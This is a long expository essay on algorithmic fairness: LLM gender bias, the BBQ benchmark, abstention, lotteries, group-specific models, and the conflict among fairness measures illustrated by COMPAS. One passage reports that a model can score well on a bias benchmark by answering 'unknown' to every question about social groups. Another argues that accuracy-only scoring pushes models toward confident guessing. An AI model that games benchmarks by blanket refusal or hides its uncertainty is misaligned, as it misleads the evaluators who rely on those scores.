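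*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) traces a similar shift through the training of OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first round of further training as in the model's first version, and 3.1 times as high after the last round, but carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male. Word counts did not explain the shift, because the text used in the first round of further training had only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly linked these occupations with men.

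Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In its 2026 results, *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that image generators showed scientists as women in only 1% to 18% of images, although women hold 48% of those jobs in American labour statistics. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares language models with real data on differences between groups. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were amplified versions of real ones, and 7% to 44% of the effects that put a group at a disadvantage had switched direction.

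### Questions the text does not settle

A translator has to pick a word, but a question-answering system can answer "unknown". Parrish and colleagues (2022) built *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, to test whether language models do so. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't identify the person, so the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds a sentence that does, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

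The benchmark reports accuracy and a bias score. For clarified questions, the bias score looks only at answers that name a person:

bias score = 2 × (share of those answers that fit the stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means the answers lean neither way, and 1 means they all fit the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark multiplies this score by the error rate, so a model that rarely guesses scores near 0. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 15 of its 20 guesses fit the stereotype. Because 75% of the guesses fit the stereotype, the score before multiplying is 0.5. Multiplying by the error rate of 20% gives a bias score of 0.1.

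The models of 2022 often guessed, and their guesses tended to follow stereotypes. Even on clarified questions, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype. For most models, the gap was above five points on questions about gender.

Later models had the opposite problem. A model that chooses "unknown" whenever a question mentions a social group gets a perfect score on the ambiguous half of the benchmark, but answers wrongly when the text makes the answer clear. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 72% of the clarified questions correctly. An early version of its successor o1 reached 94%, but did worse on the ambiguous questions because it chose "unknown" less often. A low bias score is therefore hard to interpret without both accuracy figures, since a model that refuses every question would have no measurable bias.

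### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Developers who train and select models using such tests will end up with models that guess.

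Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai's team proposes that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so an answer with probability c of being right scores c − 3(1 − c) on average, which is above zero only if c is more than 75%. The paper is about factual errors, but the arithmetic also applies to the worker whose sex is unknown. If the worker is 70% likely to be a man, "man" is the best answer under ordinary scoring, but with this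 penalty the best answer is that the text does not say.

### Declining to answer

A hiring system could do something similar by deciding only the clear cases and passing the rest to a person. This usually raises accuracy on the cases it keeps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on five datasets of images and text, letting each system decline the cases in which it had the least confidence. Average accuracy rose as the systems declined more cases, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy for some groups fell.

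When a system declines to answer low-confidence cases, its accuracy can fall because it may be confidently wrong about people who break its usual pattern. One of the datasets has photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men, and the task is to recognise blond hair. A system shown 100 blond men might be right about 40, with high confidence in only 10 of those cases, and wrong about 60, with high confidence in 30. If it declines all the low-confidence cases, it keeps 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and its accuracy for blond men drops from 40% to 25%.

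When Jones's team used systems already trained to have similar accuracy for every group, declining uncertain cases helped all the groups. So abstention works best where accuracy already differs little between groups. An employer would also need to check whose cases are declined. If the information about one group is noisier, the system may decline more cases from that group, and their outcome depends on whether the person who takes over has better information or only more time.

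### Drawing lots

Declining to answer postpones the decision, but an employer with five vacancies must eventually choose five people. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires some randomness because several people can have a real claim to the same opportunity. Always choosing the people with the highest scores gives the person just below the cutoff nothing, even when the difference in scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in them.

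Guessing a worker's sex by lottery greatly reduced accuracy because the two answers had very different chances of being right, 70% and 30%. A lottery loses much less when the options have similar chances. Suppose ten applicants for five jobs have estimated chances of success of 70%, 69% and so on down to 61%. Hiring the top five gives 3.4 successful hires on average, and drawing five names at random gives about 3.3. By drawing names, the employer loses about one successful hire in every eight rounds of recruitment.

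Selecting at random makes more difference when many employers use the same software. If ten employers each rank these applicants identically and make offers to the top five, the person in sixth place gets ten rejections. If each employer instead holds its own random draw, that person's chance of ten rejections is about one in a thousand. Jain, Creel and Wilson regard this repeated exclusion as a serious harm, because the same small error can shut a person out of a whole profession.

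There are good objections to a lottery. An applicant with a score of 70% may reasonably resent losing to someone with 61%, and an employer who makes thousands of hires will notice the lost performance. In jobs where a bad hire can injure people, even a small loss in performance may be too much. A lottery also gives rejected applicants no reason they could challenge or learn from, and a dishonest employer could repeat the draw until the preferred names came up.

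Somebody must also decide who counts as nearly equal. Someone with a score of 60% would miss this draw by one point, just as the sixth applicant missed the old cutoff. A weighted lottery, in which a higher score gives a better chance, avoids a sharp cutoff but lets in more weak candidates. Neither lottery corrects the scores. If limited evidence has pulled an able applicant's score towards a low group average, that applicant may never enter the draw.

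## How one model can serve a large group better than a small one

An able applicant may get a low score because the evidence about them is weak, but a system can also misread strong evidence. A two-year gap in a work history, for instance, might usually follow a dismissal in one group and usually mean childcare in another. A model that gives the gap a single meaning will tend to learn the one that holds in the larger group, because that group contributes more to the average error. If 90% of applicants belong to a majority and 10% to a minority:

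overall error = 0.9 × majority's error + 0.1 × minority's error

Reducing the majority's error by one percentage point therefore lowers the total as much as reducing the minority's error by nine.

*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Suppose that in the majority, everyone with a test score above zero would succeed and everyone below zero would fail, while in the minority the opposite holds. If a model sees only the score, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone above zero. With the group sizes above, this rule is 90% accurate because it is right about everyone in the majority, but it is wrong about every member of the minority.

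Telling the model who belongs to which group does not solve the problem if the model is linear, which means it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Group membership can raise or lower the total for a whole group, but a high score still raises everyone's total. If half the minority would succeed, the model could accept all of them and be right about half, but it cannot be more than 50% accurate for both groups at once. Dwork's team proves that decision trees of limited size have a similar weakness, although a tree can treat the groups differently. On some tasks, the best shared tree has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than separate trees would.

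Dwork and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in photographs. They trained a linear model to recognise people wearing suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. One of the women it ranked as most likely to be wearing a suit was in a tuxedo, which is more typical of the men's pictures. A model trained on women's suits alone did not put her in its top ten. But the two approaches disagreed about only two of those ten pictures, and both were 94.5% accurate overall. The researchers describe the result as anecdotal.

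### Separate models for separate groups

As a remedy, Dwork's team proposes training a separate model for each group. In the extreme example, both models would be perfect. A simpler option is to add group membership to a shared model, which can be enough when the groups differ modestly. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from patients' reported family history, and the quality of that information varied by race. Adding race improved the model's predictions and increased the share of Black participants among those it identified as high-risk.

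Doctors routinely take age and sex into account, but employers have much less freedom to do so. Since 1991, the section of the U.S. Code on *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) has barred employers from adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate hiring models for men and women would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

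Separate models also need enough data from every group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove in *To Split or Not to Split* that, with unlimited data, separate models never make predictions worse for any group. They help most when the groups have similar features but those features mean different things, as in Dwork's example. If the features differ too, one flexible model may do just as well. Suppose most people in one group have about 5 years of experience and succeed if they have more than 5, while most people in another have about 25 years and succeed if they have fewer than 25. A single cutoff will misjudge about half of one group, but a rule that accepts everyone between 5 and 25 years is right about nearly everybody.

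When data is limited, a small group can lose more from training on fewer examples than it gains from having its own model. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical images in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*. They measured the chance that a system ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. For the worst-served group, separate classifiers raised this figure from 78.1% to 80.4% on eye scans drawn equally from three racial groups, but lowered it from 75.1% to 73.7% on skin images with an uneven mix of ages. Tan's team therefore developed more specialised models and used them only for groups where they beat the shared model on a separate set of patients.

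Dwork and colleagues try to solve the data problem by training each group's model on the other groups' cases too, with less weight. They tested this on 47 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a social group. The method improved predictions far more often than it worsened them. When each model learned only from its own group's cases, a shared model did much better on several of the datasets.

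Someone also has to define the groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) reports that on a dataset of arrests, groups defined by a combination of race, sex and age gave better predictions than groups defined by a single attribute chosen in advance. But dividing people into more groups leaves fewer cases for each model. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) reports that giving a model people's group membership can fail to improve predictions for some of the groups that supplied this information, so developers need to check each group's results separately.

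### A gap that was not in the training data

A shared model can favour one of two groups even if they are equally large. *Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) shows this under conditions that seem fair. Its two groups also have the same base rate, every label is correct, and the model is not given group membership. The groups differ only in which feature predicts success, and how well.

The researchers' example is university admissions. In one group, only test scores predict who will succeed, and in the other, only grades do. They simulated 10,000 applicants. In each group, the averages of successful and unsuccessful applicants differed by 10 points on the predictive feature, but the standard deviation was 2 for test scores and 5 for grades. A model built for the test-score group alone was more than 99% accurate, compared with 84% to 87% for a model built for the grades group alone.

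They then used naive Bayes, a simple method that weighs each feature separately and adds up the evidence, to train one model for everybody. The true positive rates below follow from the selection rates and false positive rates that Haider and colleagues report.

| Base rate in both groups | Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Test scores | 21% | 84% | 0% |
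| 25% | Grades | 15% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | Test scores | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 50% | Grades | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| 75% | Test scores | 78% | 100% | 14% |
| 75% | Grades | 86% | 94% | 61% |

The shared model gives more weight to test scores because they are less noisy, but test scores are useless for judging the grades group. When few applicants would succeed, the model needs strong evidence to accept anyone, so it rejects most of the good candidates in the grades group. When most applicants would succeed, it needs strong evidence to reject anyone, so it accepts most of that group's weak candidates. Being accepted can harm these candidates too, and Haider's team compares it to colleges enrolling students who are likely to drop out in debt.

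Competition for places widens the gap. When a quarter of applicants were qualified but there were places for only 10%, the model selected 15% of the test-score group and 5% of the grades group. When three quarters were qualified, it selected 18% and 2%. With no limit on places, the gap almost disappeared when the researchers made grades as informative as test scores.

The proof covers only naive Bayes with two features, and naive Bayes is not the best possible shared model here. It treats successful applicants as one cluster, but they form two, one with high test scores and one with high grades. A decision tree, which can represent both clusters, selected 22% of each group when the base rate was 25%, but its true positive rates work out at about 81% for the test-score group and 60% for the grades group.

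Separate models would not remove the whole gap either. With a base rate of 25%, the best model for the grades group alone would accept about 67% of its qualified applicants, up from 40%. It would still select only 21% of the group, against 25% for the test-score group, because fewer people score above the cutoff when the evidence is weak.

Haider and colleagues expect such differences to be common, because designers tend to choose features that work for people like themselves. Their example from medicine is chest pain, long taught as the main sign of a heart attack, although women are more likely than men to have other symptoms such as nausea or jaw pain. Their experiment with real data is less convincing. In one version, they adjusted the COMPAS records so that 25% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants did not reoffend. The model predicted this outcome for 21% of white defendants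 but only 11% of Black defendants. But separate models for the two groups were about equally accurate, at 73% and 74%, so a difference in how well the features predict probably isn't the main cause of the gap.

### Three sources of a group's error

To close a gap in error rates, a developer has to know what causes it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

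group's error = error from too simple a model + error from too little data + noise

The error from too simple a model would remain even if developers averaged the predictions of many models of the same kind, each trained on a different sample. A more flexible model can reduce it. The error from too little data arises because those models make different predictions, and more cases from the affected group can reduce it. Noise is called irreducible error because neither a better model nor more cases can reduce it without new features. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula that combines these three errors needs extra weights, since a random change in the training data sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

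If noise differs between two groups, a model can give them equal error rates only by using new information or by making worse predictions than it could. Forcing error rates to be equal can therefore be a poor choice when the underlying problem is a shortage of data.

Chen's team estimates the effect of sample size by training a model on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. If the gap between the groups' errors shrinks as the sample grows, at least part of it comes from too little data. Extending the curves gives an estimate of the gap that would remain with unlimited data, but not of how much of that gap comes from noise and how much from too simple a model.

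In one case study, a random forest predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000. It missed 39% of the men who did and 45% of the women. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, but the researchers estimate that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. More detail about managerial jobs might help, because the existing features seem to explain men's pay better than women's.

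The second study predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. So a model does not always serve the largest group best, and deaths may be easier to predict in some groups than in others. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests where the hospital might look for missing information.

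The third study predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. The average squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimate from the curves that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate this gap, but they did not collect the extra reviews. In early tests, using a separate model for each group increased the error for both, because each model had less data to learn from.

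### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three theorems about similar causes: irreducible error, limited data and limited models. Than argues that these causes together make unfairness a built-in feature of machine learning, but the theorems prove less than that.

The first theorem concerns a group for which even the best rule makes some errors. Suppose this group is 20% of applicants and its lowest possible error rate is 30%, while everyone else's is 10%. The best rule has an overall error rate of 14%. If both error rates must be equal, the overall rate has to be at least 30%, because nothing can bring the harder group below that figure. More generally, let r be everyone else's error rate divided by the harder group's. When r is 1 or less:

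overall error ≥ r × harder group's lowest possible error

When r is greater than 1, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the share of people outside the harder group. The proof relies only on the overall error being a weighted average of the two groups' errors.

Equal accuracy is therefore possible, but a developer who cannot improve predictions for the harder group can reach it only by making predictions worse for everyone else. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who deliberately misteaches the stronger students to close a gap in results. They show that this can happen when a developer scores models on their total error plus a penalty for unequal errors. If the penalty counts for more than the total error, a model's score improves when it does worse on the better-served group.

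If both groups have a lowest possible error rate of 10%, the best rule has that error rate for each group, and no rule can do better. Than concludes from the first theorem that every rule is "either bad or unfair", but this rule is "bad" only in the sense that it makes unavoidable mistakes.

The second theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists but the system has to learn it from a limited number of cases. Than divides the error rate outside a chosen group by the error rate inside it, with a small minimum on the divisor to avoid dividing by nearly zero. According to the theorem, every learning method has some task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Equal error rates normally give a ratio of 1, which also meets this bound, so the theorem does not prove that the groups must be treated unequally.

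The proof shows that learning can fail badly in the worst case. Than divides everyone outside the chosen group into at least twice as many types as there are training cases, and gives each type a random label. At least half the types never appear in training, so the system can only guess their labels, and it gets at least a quarter of the people outside the group wrong on average. Real applicants are rarely so unpredictable, because similar people tend to have similar outcomes. The people with the high error rate can also be the majority, since the proof works for a chosen group of any size.

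Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This conclusion depends on how quickly the minimum value in the ratio shrinks as the sample grows. But in the worst case Than constructs, the overall error stays high whatever minimum value the developer chooses, so the fairness requirement does not cause the slow learning.

The third theorem applies the first theorem's calculation to a limited type of model. If no model of that type can get a group's error rate below 30%, equal error rates again mean an overall rate of at least 30%. A more flexible model might lower that limit, so a developer can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the model. The theorem does not cover Dwork's example, where a simple rule would be perfect for the minority. The minority does badly there because it must share a model with a larger group that needs the opposite rule.

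## Why fairness measures conflict unless prediction is perfect

Equal accuracy is one way to treat two groups alike. An employer could instead select the same share of each group, give suitable people in each group the same chance of selection, or make sure that people who score 70% are equally likely to do well whichever group they belong to. An employer who knew exactly who would do well could select every suitable person and also give scores the same meaning in each group. When predictions are imperfect and the groups have different base rates, the employer has to choose between these measures.

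### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

American researchers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities with federal funding, and critics soon asked whether job and college entrance tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of fairness that researchers proposed over the following decade.

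Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, published the first numerical definition of test bias in 1966. She considered a test biased if its predictions for a group were consistently too high or too low. She compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with the later grades of black and white students at three colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than they actually got.

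Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's definition ignored how wrong acceptances and rejections affect groups with different success rates. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 40 people in one group and 20 in another would succeed, an employer who selects 30 from the first group should select 15 from the second. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group.

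Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that definitions of fairness conflict more as a test predicts performance less accurately. He restated the definitions in terms of correlations, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance. The table gives the correlation between group membership and test scores that each definition then requires.

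| Correlation of test with performance | Cleary | Thorndike | Equal scores for equal performers | Equal average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect test) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first three definitions agree when the test predicts performance perfectly. When the test's correlation with performance is 0.5, Cleary's definition requires four times the correlation between scores and group membership that the rule of equal scores for equal performers requires. Requiring equal average scores conflicts with the other definitions even when the test is perfect, because the groups differ in actual performance. Darlington noticed that Thorndike's definition lies between two of the others, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

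Research on definitions of fairness almost stopped after 1976. By then several researchers had concluded that each definition expressed a set of values, and that no one could use statistics to choose between them. Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no clear way to show whether a test was fair. Although the question was unresolved, the US Employment Service ranked test-takers only against members of their own ethnic group from 1981 until the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores.

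### What the modern measures compare

Machine-learning researchers later arrived at many of the same definitions. The main ones compare groups in three ways:

- **Equal selection rates:** the system accepts the same share of each group. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, which *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes as a crude test, compares groups in this way.
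- **Equal error rates:** the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in each group. Cole's definition covers only the true positive rate.
- **Calibration:** of the people given a score of 70%, about 70% turn out positive in each group. A related measure for yes-or-no decisions is equal positive predictive value, which means that the same share of accepted people are suitable in each group.

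Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive value across groups. Suppose an employer accepts everyone with a calibrated score above 50%. If half of the accepted people in one group scored 60% and half 90%, 75% of them are suitable. If four-fifths of those accepted from another group scored 60% and the rest 90%, only 66% are suitable.

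A perfect system would accept every suitable person and nobody else. Its true positive rate and positive predictive value would be 100% in every group, and its false positive rate would be zero. But its selection rates would match the base rates, so if 50% of one group and 25% of another were suitable, it would select 50% and 25%. To make those rates equal, the employer would have to reject people it knew would do well or accept people it knew would not.

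### How different base rates force the measures apart

Suppose an imperfect system screens 100 applicants from one group and 200 from another. Each group has 50 suitable people, so the base rates are 50% and 25%. The system's true positive rate and positive predictive value are both 70% in each group.

| | Group of 100 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, shortlisted | 35 | 35 |
| Suitable, rejected | 15 | 15 |
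| Unsuitable, shortlisted | 15 | 15 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 35 | 135 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 15/150 = 10% |

The system shortlists 35 suitable people from each group. They must make up 70% of that group's shortlist, so each shortlist has 50 people, 15 of whom are unsuitable. One group has 50 unsuitable applicants and the other has 150, so their false positive rates are 30% and 10%.

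Chouldechova gives the general formula. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The share of a group that the system correctly accepts is p × TPR. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it wrongly accepts, and dividing by the share who are unsuitable, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

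If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the PPV is 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero.

An employer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Lowering the smaller group's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its PPV at 70% would cut its true positive rate from 70% to 23%. If both groups instead had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, their PPVs would be 78% and 54%. Moving a shared cutoff does not remove the conflict. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% received calibrated scores, and no shared cutoff closed the gap in error rates.

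In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, suitable people have the same average score in every group, and so do unsuitable people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

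The proof is short. Let y be the average score of suitable people and x the average score of unsuitable people. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so for base rates of 50% and 25%:

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5

0.25y + 0.75x = 0.25

If the base rates differ, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If they are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing between people. Equal base rates don't guarantee equal treatment. In Haider's simulation of university admissions, two groups had the same base rate but very different error rates.

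Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with human recruiters would not avoid the conflict.

Some researchers have tried to equalise the base rates by changing the training data, but this is not enough, because the applicants themselves stay the same. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies.

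Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider changing people's behaviour instead. If people respond to rewards and penalties, an institution can equalise error rates by making some decisions at random, and then adjust each group's reward or penalty until the groups behave alike. Equal error rates and equal positive predictive value (PPV) then become compatible. But the same decision may have different consequences for each group, such as a larger fine for one.

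### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. A positive case here is someone who reoffends, so a false positive harms the person wrongly rated high-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. It also rated white reoffenders low-risk more often than black reoffenders.

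Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whether they were black or white. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) notes that ProPublica had acknowledged that the software made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate. That similarity hid a large difference in the kinds of mistakes it made about each group.

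Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, her formula implies that even if PPV and the true positive rate were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for black defendants. To lower their false positive rate to the white rate, with the same PPV for both groups, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

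Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high, so those factors explained only part of the gap.

She also warns that the records may miss many offences. In the national figures she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates are misleading, and so are the fairness measures that depend on them.

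### The measure that ordinary training favours

A developer who simply minimises error still makes this choice. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores and unequal error rates.

Suppose a system gives some women a score of 70%, but only 60% of them succeed. Lowering their scores to 60% would reduce their average squared error by 0.01, so training favours the change if the system can tell these women apart from other people with the same score. Training does not similarly favour equal error rates.

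Liu and colleagues prove that a score has small calibration error when it performs nearly as well as the best possible score that also uses group membership. If its average squared error is within 0.0001 of that best score's, its calibration error averages at most four percentage points.

They also prove a minimum for the remaining inequality. They compare the average score of people with a given outcome in one group with the average score of everyone who has that outcome, and average the difference over the population. For the best possible score:

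average difference ≥ unpredictable share of the variation in outcomes × average distance of group base rates from the overall rate

If two groups are the same size and have base rates of 50% and 25%, each base rate is 12.5 points from the overall rate. If half of the variation in outcomes is unpredictable, the average difference must be at least 6.25 points. Only better information or a smaller difference in base rates can lower this minimum.

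The researchers tested the theory by predicting which of 48,842 Americans had high incomes. Ordinary logistic regression gave scores that were nearly calibrated by sex and by race, even without those attributes as inputs. Calibration improved as the training sample grew, but the inequality in scores among people with the same outcome did not shrink.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to its calibration, which ordinary training tends to produce anyway. This depends on having enough data, a sufficiently flexible model and features that contain most of the information group membership would add. Calibration also does not show that a score is good, because giving everyone their group's average is perfectly calibrated but ignores every difference between individuals.

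### Whether unequal error rates show mistreatment

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates may show only that two groups have different distributions of risk. Suppose a court detains every defendant with more than a 50% chance of reoffending. One group of 100 has 50 people with a 60% chance and 50 with a 20% chance. Another group of 100 has 20 people with a 60% chance and 80 with a 20% chance. Although the court applies the same standard to everyone, it detains 20 of the 60 people (33%) in the first group who would not reoffend, and 8 of the 72 (11%) in the second.

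In their view, a test for discrimination should examine people near the cutoff, to see whether the court holds both groups to the same standard. Error rates also include people far from the cutoff, so the rates change with the makeup of the group. If police arrested another 60 low-risk people from the first group for minor drug offences, and none of them reoffended, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 17%, even though the group would be worse off.

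Poor information about black defendants does not seem to explain the gap in Broward County. The researchers' model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white defendants. When they discarded information about black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only when predictions for black defendants were little better than chance. The researchers prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike, whereas equal error rates usually require a different cutoff for each group. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that enforcing formal definitions of fairness typically leads to policies that are worse on every goal than some available alternative.

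A gap in error rates therefore cannot prove discrimination by itself, but it can still be harmful. In the court example, someone who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be detained if they belong to the first group.

A person's estimated risk also depends on what the court or employer chooses to record. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that noisier information gives a group less extreme scores. A difference in risk distributions can therefore come from worse information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that missing information can cause harm, and describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated by race even while it refused loans to reliable black applicants in neighbourhoods with many defaults. Their defence of unequal error rates is therefore convincing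 only if the decision-maker has used the relevant information and chosen a sound label.

Hellman replies that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to look for biased data, or for an earlier injustice that the software is making worse, rather than as unfair in itself. This seems a sensible way to read the COMPAS figures, since arrest records could contain both problems.

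In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticises most definitions of bias for treating it as a departure from the decision-maker's own goals, such as profit. Under these definitions, a lender that maximises profit can count as unbiased whatever happens to disadvantaged borrowers. Kasy would instead measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

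### Longer checklists

*The Pokémon Theorem*, by Smola and Smola, proves that no finite checklist can certify that a system is fair, however many measures an auditor adds. Each check compares one aspect of the groups' data, so a system can pass every check while the groups still differ in some other way. For example, a system might select equal shares of two groups at cutoffs of 60%, 70% and 80%, but unequal shares at 75%. This can happen even when the groups' base rates are equal.

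Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible failure of fairness, even one that nobody would object to. The theorem therefore shows that checklists have limits, but it doesn't show that every system mistreats someone. A finite checklist can also be enough for a restricted set of comparisons. For example, ten checks can cover every weighted sum of ten features.

*The Pokémon Theorem* also extends the earlier impossibility results. When base rates differ between two groups, calibrated scores cannot have the same distribution in both. Scores with equal distributions and equal error rates then have no predictive value, and the same is true of features. Scores that are calibrated and have equal error rates at every cutoff must be perfect.

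Approximate fairness is still possible. If a yes-or-no system has equal error rates in both groups, then:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose 50% of one group and 25% of another are suitable, and a system accepts 70% of suitable people (the true positive rate) and 20% of unsuitable people (the false positive rate) in both groups. The groups' selection rates then differ by 12.5 points. To reduce that difference to 5 points while keeping error rates equal across the groups, the true positive rate could be at most 20 points above the false positive rate. A system that accepts 60% of suitable people and 40% of unsuitable people would meet this limit, but it would be much worse at telling suitable people from unsuitable ones.

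The best measure depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended. It also suggests calibration for a medical score that a doctor has to interpret. Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring. Even perfect predictions would produce unequal selection rates when base rates differ, so an employer who adopts this measure needs a reason other than accuracy.

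## Why people object to accurate generalisations about groups

Suppose an employer's records show that young women leave a job sooner, on average, than young men. Using that pattern to score applicants would reduce the employer's errors, but it would also lower the score of someone like the applicant in *Differences That Make a Difference*, a well-qualified and ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. She asks the employer not to judge her by her group. The employer could answer that the pattern is real and that ignoring it would mean more bad hires. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with that answer.

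### When the generalisation is false

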